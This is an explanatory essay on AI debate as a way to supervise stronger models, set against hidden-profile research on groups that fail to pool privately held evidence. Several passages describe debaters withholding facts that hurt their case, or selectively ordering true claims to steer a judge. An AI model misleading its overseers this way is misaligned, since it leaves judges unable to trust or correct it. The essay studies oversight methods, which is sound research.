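# Whether AI debate brings out privately held evidence or rewards consensus

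## Two kinds of AI debate, and who holds the evidence

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that are more capable than whoever has to check their work. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks a winner. The judge does not need to be able to answer the question unaided. Proponents hope that each debater will look for flaws in the other's case, and that a judge who could not assess the whole answer can still decide whether a particular flaw is real.

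How well AI debate works depends partly on who holds the evidence. If only one participant knows the fact that settles the question, that fact helps the judge only if the participant mentions it and the judge believes it and gives it enough weight to change the verdict. Social psychologists have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s, testing whether committees whose members each know something different can combine what they know. But their experiments and those on AI debate mostly study different situations, and the word "debate" covers two quite different procedures.

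### A judge who cannot check the work

Developers depend on human feedback to make a model behave as people want, as Carro, Mester and colleagues point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). People rate the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards answers that earn high ratings. This breaks down when the rater cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), describe it as a gap in knowledge, where the AI knows things outside its evaluator's expertise.

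*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate to the field and ranked tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others a person cannot perform but can recognise when they go well, such as a robot doing a backflip. In harder tasks, the answers have flaws too subtle for the person to find. A second system could point out these flaws, but its criticisms may have flaws of their own that somebody else has to point out, and continuing this exchange of claims and objections far enough produces a debate.

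Their model for this kind of debate was the board game Go. If a program much stronger than any human proposes a move, a novice can't judge it. But a second copy of the program can show the best reply, the first can answer that, and the two can play to the end of the game, when the novice only has to count the score.

### Oversight debate

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five parts:

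1. Both agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs instructions, and the proposal suggests something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debates serve mainly to train the agents. Once the agents have learned to play well, a user can stop after the second step and take the answer.

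In one of the paper's examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that Bali is impossible because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They have followed one line of argument to a point the judge can assess, without listing everything relevant to the choice. Alice mentioned the passport because that was her way to win.

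The approach depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others, and offer a mathematical argument for why the game could be powerful if it holds. In the argument, they replace the human judge with a fast algorithm *H* that looks at a question *q* and returns yes or no. Alone, *H* settles only questions it can answer directly. If one agent may supply a supporting statement *x*, *H* can settle any question for which a checkable proof exists. This is written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning that some *x* makes *H* return yes. If an opponent may reply with *y*, the formula becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), and Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. Each further round adds another layer to the formula. If the number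 of rounds may grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, perfect play answers every problem in the class PSPACE, meaning every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy for what human judges and real models might achieve.

The symbol ∀*y* reflects the assumption that Bob will find a refutation if one exists. A strong enough Bob can work out a refutation that is a piece of reasoning, but if the refutation is a fact that only Alice knows, he can't find it however skilled he is, and her false statement goes unrefuted.

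The original design avoids this difficulty by making the debaters as alike as possible. Both receive the question, and both can run on the same network weights, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues also suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations from earlier turns, so that neither holds private information and the two become in effect one agent arguing against itself.

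In the original proposal, the agents choose what to argue for, and nobody has to defend a falsehood. Later experiments usually change this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. In each round, the debaters read the earlier rounds and write their arguments simultaneously. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer. In an interactive version, the judge can also put questions or comments to the debaters after each round, and everyone sees them. The judge tries to find the correct answer, while each debater tries to get its own answer chosen. To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues sample many drafts of an argument and keep the one that a separate model predicts the judge will find most convincing, regardless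 of which answer is true.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To find out what the second debater contributes, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, the baseline Michael and colleagues used in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. The judge questions the expert for a fixed number of rounds and then decides. The expert tries to persuade the judge, as a debater would, but the judge's questions are the only check on what the expert leaves out.

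A consultant told to defend an answer it would never have given may argue badly, which makes debate look good by comparison. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore prefer "open" consultancy, in which the model works out its own answer and then argues for it. In their version of debate, which is also open, one model proposes a solution and a critic decides for itself whether to agree.

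### Agent discussion

The other procedure called debate has no outside judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) give several copies of a language model the same problem, which each copy solves independently. Each copy then sees the others' answers and reasoning and is told to use them to update its own answer. The cycle repeats, and most of their tests use three copies and two rounds. The aim is for the copies to agree on one answer, but if they still differ, a vote can decide it.

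In one of their examples, agents calculate how many gems are in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answers 225 and another answers 595, which is correct. After reading the second agent's working, the first corrects part of its own and gets 560, then accepts 595 a round later. Everything needed for the answer was in the question, so the agents had only reasoning to exchange.

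The literature often calls this procedure "multi-agent debate". "Agent discussion" is a better name, and debate before a judge can be called "oversight debate". Elasky and colleagues make the same distinction. In Du and colleagues' procedure, no agent gains by having its first answer prevail, and an agent that gives way is following its instructions. In oversight debate, a debater that gives way loses. Because the incentives differ so sharply, a finding that agents in a discussion drift towards a common view does not show that opposed debaters would do the same. Likewise, a finding that opposed debaters expose each other's mistakes is weak evidence about how agents behave when they have to agree.

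### Shared facts, private facts and the hidden profile

The terms for who knows what come from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). A shared fact is known to every participant before the discussion starts. A private fact, which psychologists usually call "unshared information", is known to only one participant. To keep the analysis simple, Stasser and Titus left out facts that two or three members of a larger group know.

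Suppose a group of four must choose between two options. All four hold the same evidence, worth 3 points in favour of the wrong option, and each also holds a different private fact, worth 1 point in favour of the right one. Each member sees 3 points against 1 and picks the wrong option. If they pooled what they know, the shared evidence would still count only once but the four private facts would add up, so the right option would win by 4 points to 3.

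This is a hidden profile, a task in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and the private facts, once pooled, reveal the right one. In a vote, all four members choose the wrong option. Adding up their separate tallies widens the wrong option's lead to 12 against 4, because it counts the shared evidence four times. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a courtroom version. Three people all know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows a different exonerating one, so each alone leans towards "guilty" although the evidence as a whole favours "not guilty". Weighting their votes by confidence, on the assumption that the three judgments are independent, also returns "guilty".

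Partial disclosure may not be enough either. In the four-person example, a member who hears one colleague's private fact still counts 3 points for the wrong option and 2 for the right one. A second fact ties the count, and only a third puts the right option ahead. Irving and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own game, which follows one line of argument while many judgments combine several. They suggest having one debater summarize all the evidence and letting the other challenge any item in the summary. They expect this to work perfectly when the considerations simply add up, as the points do here, but are unsure about messier cases.

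In a manifest profile, by contrast, each member's own facts already favour the right option. If the shared evidence in the example were worth only half a point, every member would see 1 against ½ and choose correctly before anyone spoke. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* uses the term only for tasks in which everyone receives all the information. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) calls that condition the full profile.

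In a hidden profile task, participants normally do not know which of their facts are private, so a member may keep quiet about one because they assume everyone has read it. In many of these tasks, the "right" answer is right only relative to the information the group holds. Stasser and Titus define the best option as the one that most of the group's combined information supports, but facts that nobody in the group has could favor a different option.

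### Four layouts of evidence

An oversight debate has two debaters and a judge, and the same seven points of evidence can be distributed among them in very different ways. The table shows four layouts, using the numbers from the example.

| Layout | What the debaters hold | What the judge holds |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Both debaters see the evidence | Each has everything: 4 against 3 for the right option | None of it |
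| (b) Each debater holds different facts | Each has the shared evidence and two of the private facts: 3 against 2 for the wrong option | At most the shared evidence |
| (c) One debater alone holds the decisive facts | One has everything, the other only the shared evidence | At most the shared evidence |
| (d) Nobody has a special fact | Each has everything and can work out what it implies | Everything, but with less ability to work it out |

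Under (a), any fact that hurts one debater helps the other, who also has it. Irving and colleagues built a small game on this pattern. Two agents see a picture of a handwritten digit, each claims to know which digit it is, and they take turns revealing single pixels to a judge who sees nothing else. They can choose pixels to mislead, but they cannot lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues firmly hold that debate needs some such guarantee, because debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin stays out of sight. The game also shows why this layout became popular. Systems that reason better than people were scarce in 2018, so the experimenters gave the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for better reasoning.

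In (b), neither debater can supply what the other leaves out. Four committee members who all want the best choice have every reason to mention whatever they know, while two debaters competing to win have reason to mention only the facts that help their own side. Because sides are assigned, a debater may hold facts that help its opponent.

That conflict is sharpest in (c). If the decisive facts support the side their holder is arguing for, the holder will want to produce them, but the judge may not believe something the other debater cannot confirm. If the facts support the other side, the holder can say nothing, and its opponent won't know what to ask for. Silence then hurts the holder only if the judge treats it as a bad sign. A debater can also leave out facts without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines how, even when a debate ends in a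 correct verdict, debaters may steer what else the judge learns by choosing which true claims to present and in what order.

In layout (d), the debaters have no private fact to disclose. The judge can read the same computer program or logic puzzle as the debaters, but needs help seeing whether the proposed solution is correct. This layout is hard to separate from (a) in practice, because a stronger model has usually also learned more facts in training. Carro and colleagues, for example, give their debaters no privileged source and use a stronger model to debate before weaker judges, but their questions concern technical developments that most human judges will know little about.

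Research covers the four layouts unevenly. Hidden-profile experiments use a cooperative version of (b), in which members hold different facts and are supposed to want the same outcome. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes even added payments that gave all members a common purpose. *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, by Toma and Butera, is an exception that compares cooperating groups with competing ones. Li and colleagues apply the cooperative design to AI agents with a set of tasks called HiddenBench.

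Most experiments on oversight debate study (a) or (d). In the best-known ones, which use (a), both debaters read a passage that the judge never sees. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) calls this information-asymmetric debate. The asymmetry is between the debaters and the judge, while the debaters themselves usually have the same information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), observe that much of the experimental work has differentiated the debaters only by who speaks first. Elasky and colleagues, who let the judge see both the problem and the proposed answer, use (d). The adversarial forms of (b) and (c), where a debater can gain by withholding a fact, have had much less attention.

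## Why groups talk about what everyone already knows

The first evidence that groups neglect private facts came from a mock election. Stasser and Titus invented three candidates for student body president and wrote a profile of 16 items for each, such as grades, hobbies and views on dormitory rules. A separate sample of students had already rated how attractive the items were. Each profile had four unattractive items. Candidate A also had eight attractive items and four neutral ones, while B and C each had four attractive and eight neutral, so A was the best choice on the full evidence.

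Students then met in groups of four to pick a candidate. In one condition, every member read the complete profiles. In the other two, each member read ten of the 16 items about each candidate, eight that everyone saw and two that only that member saw, so the group together still had all 16. Stasser and Titus chose the private items so that each member saw all four of A's drawbacks but only two of A's eight strengths. In the "consensus" version, each member also saw all four of B's strengths and just one of B's four drawbacks, so the items each member read favoured B on balance. In the "conflict" version, the items favoured B for two members and C for the other two.

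The researchers warned all the groups that members might have different information. They also collected the profiles before the discussion, so the students had to talk from memory.

| Condition | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Complete profiles for everyone | 67% | 83% of 18 groups |
| Private facts, everyone's reading favours B | 25% | 24% of 21 groups |
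| Private facts, readings split between B and C | 21% | 12% of 17 groups |

Discussion mostly strengthened the preferences members already had. Support for A rose from 67% to 85% among students with complete profiles, and support for B rose from 61% to 75% in the consensus version. Stasser and Titus had expected the split between B and C to make groups search more widely and uncover A, but it did not.

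Members' preferences before the discussion predicted most group decisions. When three of the four members agreed at the start, their candidate won in 24 of 25 groups. When two agreed and the others each preferred someone else, the pair's candidate won in 13 of 16. The seven groups with private facts that chose A all happened to include at least two members who had preferred A from the start. After the discussion, students in groups with private facts recalled more of the winner's strengths than before, but no more of its drawbacks, although most of what their colleagues could have told them about the winner was negative.

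### The arithmetic of mentioning a fact

Stasser and Titus proposed that two things determine what a group talks about. Members tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. A fact that many members hold also has more chances of coming up, even if no one is biased.

Suppose each member mentions any given fact they hold with probability *p*, independently of the others. A fact held by *n* members stays out of the discussion only if all *n* fail to mention it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it comes up is therefore

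1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.3, a private fact comes up 30% of the time. A fact shared by four members comes up 76% of the time, and one shared by seven comes up 92% of the time. If each of four members holds one private fact, the chance that all four facts come up is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 1%. In the earlier four-person example, all four facts had to come up for every member to see that the right option was ahead.

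By the same calculation, the group in the consensus version of the election gets a badly distorted picture of the candidates. A's four drawbacks are shared, so on average the group hears about three of them, but it hears only 2.4 of A's eight attractions because those are private. It hears three of B's four attractions and 1.2 of B's four drawbacks. The group therefore hears more against A than for it, even though nobody has concealed anything.

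A value of 0.3 is realistic for this task. When Lightle, Kagel and Arkes repeated the election for *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, their students correctly wrote down only 33% of what they had just read. The researchers calculated that, with the payments they offered, group members would have to remember more than 58% for A's expected value to exceed B's, even if members shared everything they remembered.

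### Private facts come up late

The formula treats a discussion as a single draw. In a longer conversation, the group starts to run out of shared facts, so a larger share of the facts left to mention is private. Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys built this into the sampling model, as Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007) explain in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*. In a simple version, each member of a group of four has a fresh 30% chance in every round of mentioning each fact they hold.

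| Rounds completed | A given shared fact has come up | A given private fact has come up | All four private facts have come up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 30% | 1% |
| 2 | 94% | 51% | 7% |
| 3 | 99% | 66% | 19% |
| 5 | over 99% | 83% | 48% |

By the second round, a private fact is slightly more likely than a shared one to come up for the first time. This calculation overstates how well the group would do, since a member who has forgotten a fact doesn't get a new chance to mention it each round.

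Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys (1994), in *Information sharing in decision-making groups*, also found that groups discussed shared information first. They asked groups of three to choose a lecturer for an introductory psychology course, and the groups discussed much more of their shared information than of their private information. Groups trained in decision-making discussed more of both kinds and did not begin with the shared information.

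Physicians behave similarly. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two invented cases to diagnose, with some details known to all three and the rest divided among them. The teams were more likely to mention shared details than private ones, and mentioned them earlier. Team leaders repeated more case information than the other members did, and repeated private details at a steadily rising rate during the discussion. In a second study of physician teams, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) found that discussing private details made diagnoses more accurate, while discussing shared ones did not. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found a similar result in groups guessing which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount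 of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

A group that settles early therefore stops just as useful information is starting to come out. Brodbeck and colleagues describe groups that trade preferences until a majority position emerges and then adopt it. They cite a study in which about a third of juries took early and frequent votes, while another third reviewed the evidence before turning to the verdict. When members find at the start that they agree, they have even less reason to keep talking. This does little harm in a manifest profile, where the early majority is right, but in a hidden profile the members agree early because they have all read the same misleading facts.

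### Influence without discussion

A widely known fact can also dominate a decision without anyone mentioning it. In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) had groups of three read short descriptions of students and judge the students, first individually and then together. They found that a piece of information influenced a group's judgment in proportion to the number of members who held it before the discussion, mostly through the opinions members formed before they met.

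Averaging is enough to produce the effect. Suppose three people are estimating a student's grade, and reading the student's poor attendance record lowers a person's estimate by 0.6 grade points. The average falls by 0.6 if all three have read the record, but by only 0.2 if one has. A fact known to one member therefore has a third of the weight of a fact known to all three.

A private fact gets its full weight only if the other two members hear it and revise their estimates. Gigone and Hastie saw little of this. According to Brodbeck and colleagues, their groups made an average of 36 decisions in 56 minutes, and "exchanged and combined their opinions but paid little attention to anything else". About a minute and a half per decision leaves little time for evidence, so the pace may partly explain the size of the effect. But combining opinions also fits the election experiment, where the members'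 starting preferences predicted most of the results. Mentioning a private fact may therefore not be enough if the members have already formed their opinions and then combine those.

### How strong the pattern is

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have measured these effects. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) covered 72 studies with 4,795 groups. The overall correlation between sharing information and performing well was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.50 when researchers measured the sharing of private facts, and 0.32 when they measured how openly a team talked in general.

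Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 23 results from hidden profile tasks to measure how strongly groups favour shared facts. They found a correlation of 0.69 between whether a fact was shared and how long the group discussed it. The correlation would be about zero if groups gave equal time to shared and private information. Teams also exchanged more information when more of their members could have reached the right answer alone and when members resembled each other, so the teams with the most to gain from pooling what they knew exchanged less.

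*I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports results from the second meta-analysis, which combined 65 hidden profile studies (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012). Decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of the private information a group brought out, but at only 0.25 with the share of the discussion spent on that information. A group can apparently spend most of its time on shared facts and still do well, as long as the private ones come out at some point.

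These are correlations, and groups that pool more information may also be better in other ways. The effect of how evidence is distributed among members is easier to establish, because experimenters assign the distribution. Lu and colleagues found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Brodbeck and colleagues reviewed success rates on hidden profiles for groups working without special help, and most were between 0% and 30%. The participants ranged from students to senior practitioners.

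### When groups lean hardest on shared facts

Adding members to a group makes shared facts more likely to come up, but not private ones. In the formula, going from four members to seven raises a shared fact's chance of being mentioned from 76% to 92%, while a private fact's chance stays at 30%. In hidden profile experiments, larger groups talk for longer and spend a greater share of the discussion on shared information, as *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* notes from earlier research, but they do not reliably bring out more private information or make better decisions.

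Private facts also make up less of what a group hears when a larger proportion of the facts are shared. Take a group of four with 12 facts and *p* = 0.3. If four facts are shared and eight are private, private facts make up about 44% of what the group can expect to hear. If eight are shared and four are private, they make up about a sixth.

Giving people too much to remember lowers *p* itself. In their first experiment, Lightle and colleagues gave each student 30 ratings to memorise, and groups working from memory found the best candidate in 2 of 18 cases. In a second experiment, they cut the number to 12. Students then remembered 85% of the ratings correctly, and groups found the best candidate in 14 of 40 cases. This was an improvement, but only about as good as picking one of the three candidates at random.

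A group's beliefs about its task also make a difference. Stasser and Stewart, in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), gave students a murder mystery to read and discuss. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to work out who was guilty, while others believed they did not and would have to make a judgment. When the critical clues were private, 67% of the groups that believed they had enough evidence named the right suspect, compared with 35% of the others. The groups that believed they could solve the case also focused more on the critical clues. Someone who believes there is an answer to find has a reason to keep looking after the group has agreed.

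The meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch is consistent with this. The correlation for time spent on shared facts was 0.86 for matters of judgment and 0.62 for problems with a demonstrable answer, although the first figure is based on only four results.

Many of these experiments may exaggerate the problem because of how they present the evidence. Each item usually describes only one option, so a member might learn A's view on dormitory rules but not B's. In *Effects of the information environment on group discussions and decisions*, Reimer, Kuendig and colleagues (2007) compared such items with ones that covered every option. Groups given the second kind favoured shared information less strongly and found the hidden option more often.

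People also seem to gain socially from repeating what others already know. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, a review of this research, group members rate each other as more capable when they mention shared information. Leaders and recognised experts, who have less need to prove themselves, bring up private facts more readily. Low-status members may wait until they have earned some respect, which is another reason private facts come up late.

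### Errors that nobody can correct

Lightle, Kagel and Arkes instead think that groups fail because members misremember some facts, and the group can correct these errors only when another member has read the same fact.

Their first experiment used the same pattern of evidence as the original election, but replaced the descriptions with plain ratings of positive, neutral or negative. Students earned a dollar for each positive rating of the candidate their group chose and lost 50 cents for each negative one. In the first three rounds they discussed the candidates from memory, and nearly all the groups failed to find the best one. In the last two rounds they brought their information sheets, and all 12 groups found the best candidate. The rounds with sheets always came last, so practice may have helped. But the students never learned how good the rejected candidates were, and none of the six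 groups succeeded in the third round, after two rounds of practice.

The second experiment, with the smaller load, was designed to find the cause. Students remembered 85% of the ratings correctly, misremembered 13% and left out only about 2%. If they had pooled all their correct memories and made no mistakes, groups should have found the best candidate 78% of the time, but they did so only 35% of the time. The students did not seem to be withholding information, since they completed most of the checklists on which groups recorded what members told them. Groups also chose the candidate with the highest checklist total, or one tied for it, 93% of the time, which suggests they were using the information properly even though some of it was wrong.

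When a student misremembered a shared rating, the group still entered the right one on its checklist in 124 of 141 cases. When a student misremembered a private rating, nobody else had seen it and could correct the mistake. In a hidden profile, members who honestly check each other's memories therefore correct errors in the case for the wrong option but not in the case for the right one. Lightle and colleagues estimated that groups would have succeeded about 67% of the time if they had corrected private errors at the same rate as shared ones. Students also remembered drawbacks of their preferred candidate less well than other facts, as Stasser and Titus would have predicted, but by the same kind of estimate this prevented at most two or three successes in 40.

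Groups also have a sensible reason to spend so much time on shared facts. If four people have read the same rating and remember it differently, they need to work out what it was.

Memory errors are a persuasive explanation for this experiment, but it is less clear how well they explain others. A list of bare ratings is probably easier to misremember than a description of a person, and Lightle and colleagues admit that they do not know exactly how relevant their results are to the rest of the literature. Earlier experiments had also let people use their notes, but Lightle and colleagues knew of none in which every group then succeeded. Their own students had a formula that converted the ratings into money, so they could find the best candidate by addition. Memory errors also do not easily explain why believing that a murder mystery has a solution should nearly double a group's chance of solving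 it. Bad memory probably accounts for a good part of the failure in these experiments, and the way groups talk and reach agreement accounts for much of the rest. Groups may also hear a fact correctly and still give it too little weight.

### Agents that can reread their documents

An AI agent normally has its documents in its context, the text it can read while composing an answer. This removes much of the forgetting that hampered the students. If forgetting were the only problem, groups of agents should do about as well as the 12 groups that kept their sheets.

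The sampling formula still applies, but *p* now depends on what an agent includes in its messages. An agent that lists every fact in its documents has a *p* of 1, so private facts are as certain to come up as shared ones. An agent that names its preferred option and gives three reasons has a much lower *p*, and it can leave out a private fact as a forgetful student would. The instructions, the length of the messages and the number of rounds all affect whether private facts come up. Many discussions among agents are short. Most of the tests by Du and colleagues ran for two rounds, which would leave about half of the private facts unmentioned according to the table above.

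The assumption of independence fits agents less well, because four copies of one model may well make the same choice about whether to mention a shared fact. If their choices matched perfectly, a shared fact would come up 30% of the time instead of 76%, and being widely known would no longer make it more likely to be discussed. But when it did come up, all four copies would mention it.

Agents can also misread a document or invent a detail. Other agents with the same document can catch the mistake, but they can't check a private fact unless its holder also shares the source text. Keeping documents in view makes errors rarer, but errors about private documents remain just as hard to correct.

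The common knowledge effect does not depend on memory, and it is a risk for agent discussion. If agents form their first answers separately, mostly from the same documents, a vote or an average will give the shared facts extra weight, however accurately each agent has read them.

In oversight debate, *p* also depends on which side a fact helps. If only one debater holds a fact and it hurts that debater's case, *p* may be close to zero in every round, so extra time will help a judge much less than it helps a committee whose members have private facts to share.

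## Why evidence that is heard may still not change the verdict

Even when members of a group share every private fact, the group may choose the wrong option because they give the new facts too little weight. To isolate this problem, psychologists removed the discussion and had people decide alone from a written record containing every relevant fact, much as the judge of an oversight debate reads a transcript and names a winner.

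### Reading a complete discussion

In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003), participants received part of the information about three job candidates and named their favourite. They then read an invented transcript of a group discussion that mentioned every fact but reached no decision. Participants rated each fact for importance, accuracy and how strongly it supported or opposed a candidate, then made a final choice.

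Most readers whose first information was misleading still failed to find the best candidate. They rated facts that supported their favourite higher than facts that counted against it, and this difference statistically accounted for their tendency to keep their first choice. Readers whose first information was representative showed the same bias, but it favoured the right candidate.

Toma, Gilles and Butera (2013), in *Strategic use of preference confirmation in group decision making*, found a similar pattern in a small pilot study about a car accident. After reading clues from two fictitious colleagues, 15 of 20 students kept the suspect they had first named. In the main experiment, when the colleagues favoured other suspects, 14 of 20 students kept their first choice if they were competing with the colleagues for a promotion, compared with 4 of 20 if they were cooperating. A judge with nothing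 to win may therefore find it easier to abandon a first impression than the competing students did.

Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's transcripts had two features that could have misled readers. Whenever a speaker mentioned a shared fact, the others confirmed that they had it too. The transcripts also imitated real conversation, so filler surrounded the evidence about each candidate. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) tested each feature in a separate experiment.

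In the first study, 90 students read about three candidates for a professorship. Candidate A was the best on the full evidence, but the two other speakers in the transcript the students read always had information favouring B. Some students started with information favouring B, and others with information favouring C. For the students who started with C, the facts that other speakers confirmed favoured B instead of their first choice. Of these students, 58% stayed with C, 19% moved to B and 23% chose A. Among students who started with B, 58% also stayed with their first choice, so having other people confirm the supporting facts made no visible difference. Each condition had only about 25 people in the analysis, and the candidates' descriptions did not rotate between conditions, so some of the result may come from the particular descriptions.

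### The same three lists, in a different order

In their second experiment, Faulmüller and colleagues replaced the transcript with three plain lists. Each list contained all six of B's strengths but only two of B's six drawbacks. It also had all three of A's drawbacks but only three of A's nine strengths. A reader would tend to prefer B after seeing one list but should prefer A after combining all three.

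| How people received the facts | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| One complete list without repeats | 87% of 15 people |
| All three lists at once | 78% of 18 people |
| One list, then a first choice, then the other two lists | 25% of 16 people |
| One list each, then a first choice, then discussion in threes | 7% of 15 groups |

People in the second and third rows read the same three lists and had as much time as they needed, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the gap between those rows. The samples are small, since 25% is four people and 7% is a single group. The gap between 78% and 25% is still too large to put down to chance, but the gap between 25% and 7% could be due to chance.

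Faulmüller and colleagues used these figures to estimate how much of the groups' failure came from members clinging to their first choices. Suppose that each member of a group of three has an independent 25% chance of recognising the best candidate once all the facts are out. If the majority decides, at least two members must recognise it, which happens with probability

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16.

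If a single member who sees the answer can always persuade the others, the probability is

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58.

Under majority rule, members' attachment to their first choices nearly explains the groups' 7% success rate, even without bad discussion. Under the more generous rule, that attachment would still make about 42% of groups fail, and discussion would have to account for the remaining failures. But the 25% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 16 people. A standard 95% interval runs from about 7% to 52%, so the predicted success rate under the more generous rule could be anywhere between 20% and 89%.

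It is also unclear which part of the procedure caused the harm. People in the third row saw one list before the others, under the label "your information", and then recorded a choice. Faulmüller and colleagues acknowledge that the label may have contributed, because people tend to rate their own information more highly. The study had no condition in which people read one list first without naming a favourite. An unrecorded leaning might have been enough. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) set out to test whether people interpret new information in favour of their initial disposition even before they have committed to anything.

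### Why a contrary fact counts for less

Faulmüller and colleagues offer an explanation that does not assume people are stubborn. When a new fact fits what someone believes, they accept it. When it conflicts, either the fact or the belief must be wrong, so they examine the fact more closely and are more likely to find a weakness in it. A reader who prefers B and learns that people find A helpful may wonder which people, and how many, but is less likely to ask this about praise for B.

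Oversight debate might reduce this imbalance, since each debater has a reason to attack the other's evidence, including facts the judge would have accepted unexamined because they fit the judge's belief. But debaters also attack facts that ought to change the judge's mind, and a judge who already doubts those facts may readily accept the objections.

Social validation is a second reason why private facts carry less weight. People judge a fact to be more accurate and relevant when they learn that others know it too. This is often sensible, because two witnesses are usually more reliable than one. In a hidden profile, however, only the shared facts gain weight this way.

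In a hidden profile, most of the shared facts also fit people's preferences, so the effects of sharing and preference are easy to confuse. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2003), in *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung*, found that each has its own effect on how people evaluate information. Their participants also preferred to discuss and request information that fitted their preferences. A judge who can question the debaters might therefore use the questions to gather more support for what they already believe.

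The bias against new facts does not always appear. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, analysed the choices of 116 students between two job candidates who looked equally good at first. Three further information sheets then showed that the candidate the student had not chosen was better. Across the whole sample, students showed no significant bias in rating the private facts on those sheets. But the bias was stronger among students who heard that most of their group agreed with them than among those who heard that everyone else disagreed. Of the students with majority support, 22% chose the better candidate, compared with 53% of those who heard nothing about the others' preferences.

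In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, a study of individual decisions in hidden profiles, participants who listed and organised all the information about the candidates were more likely to find the best one. A debate judge may likewise do better by putting the evidence in a table than by only reading the transcript.

### People who judge AI debates

Carro and colleagues tested whether an AI debate can correct judges who start with a false belief. They wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, about each of ten technologies and scientific developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that the country only paid for exploratory research. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will find the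 false statement easier to believe.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Across five experiments, the researchers collected judgments from 507 people, each of whom saw one debate or consultancy. Participants first gave their general belief about the technology, then chose one of the two specific statements and rated their confidence. They repeated these steps after reading the arguments. About half the people in each experiment started with the correct general belief.

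| | People | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, and consultancy produced no improvement. But the comparison between the two is weaker than it looks, because the debate judges started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The nine-point gap between the final scores could also easily be chance with samples of this size.

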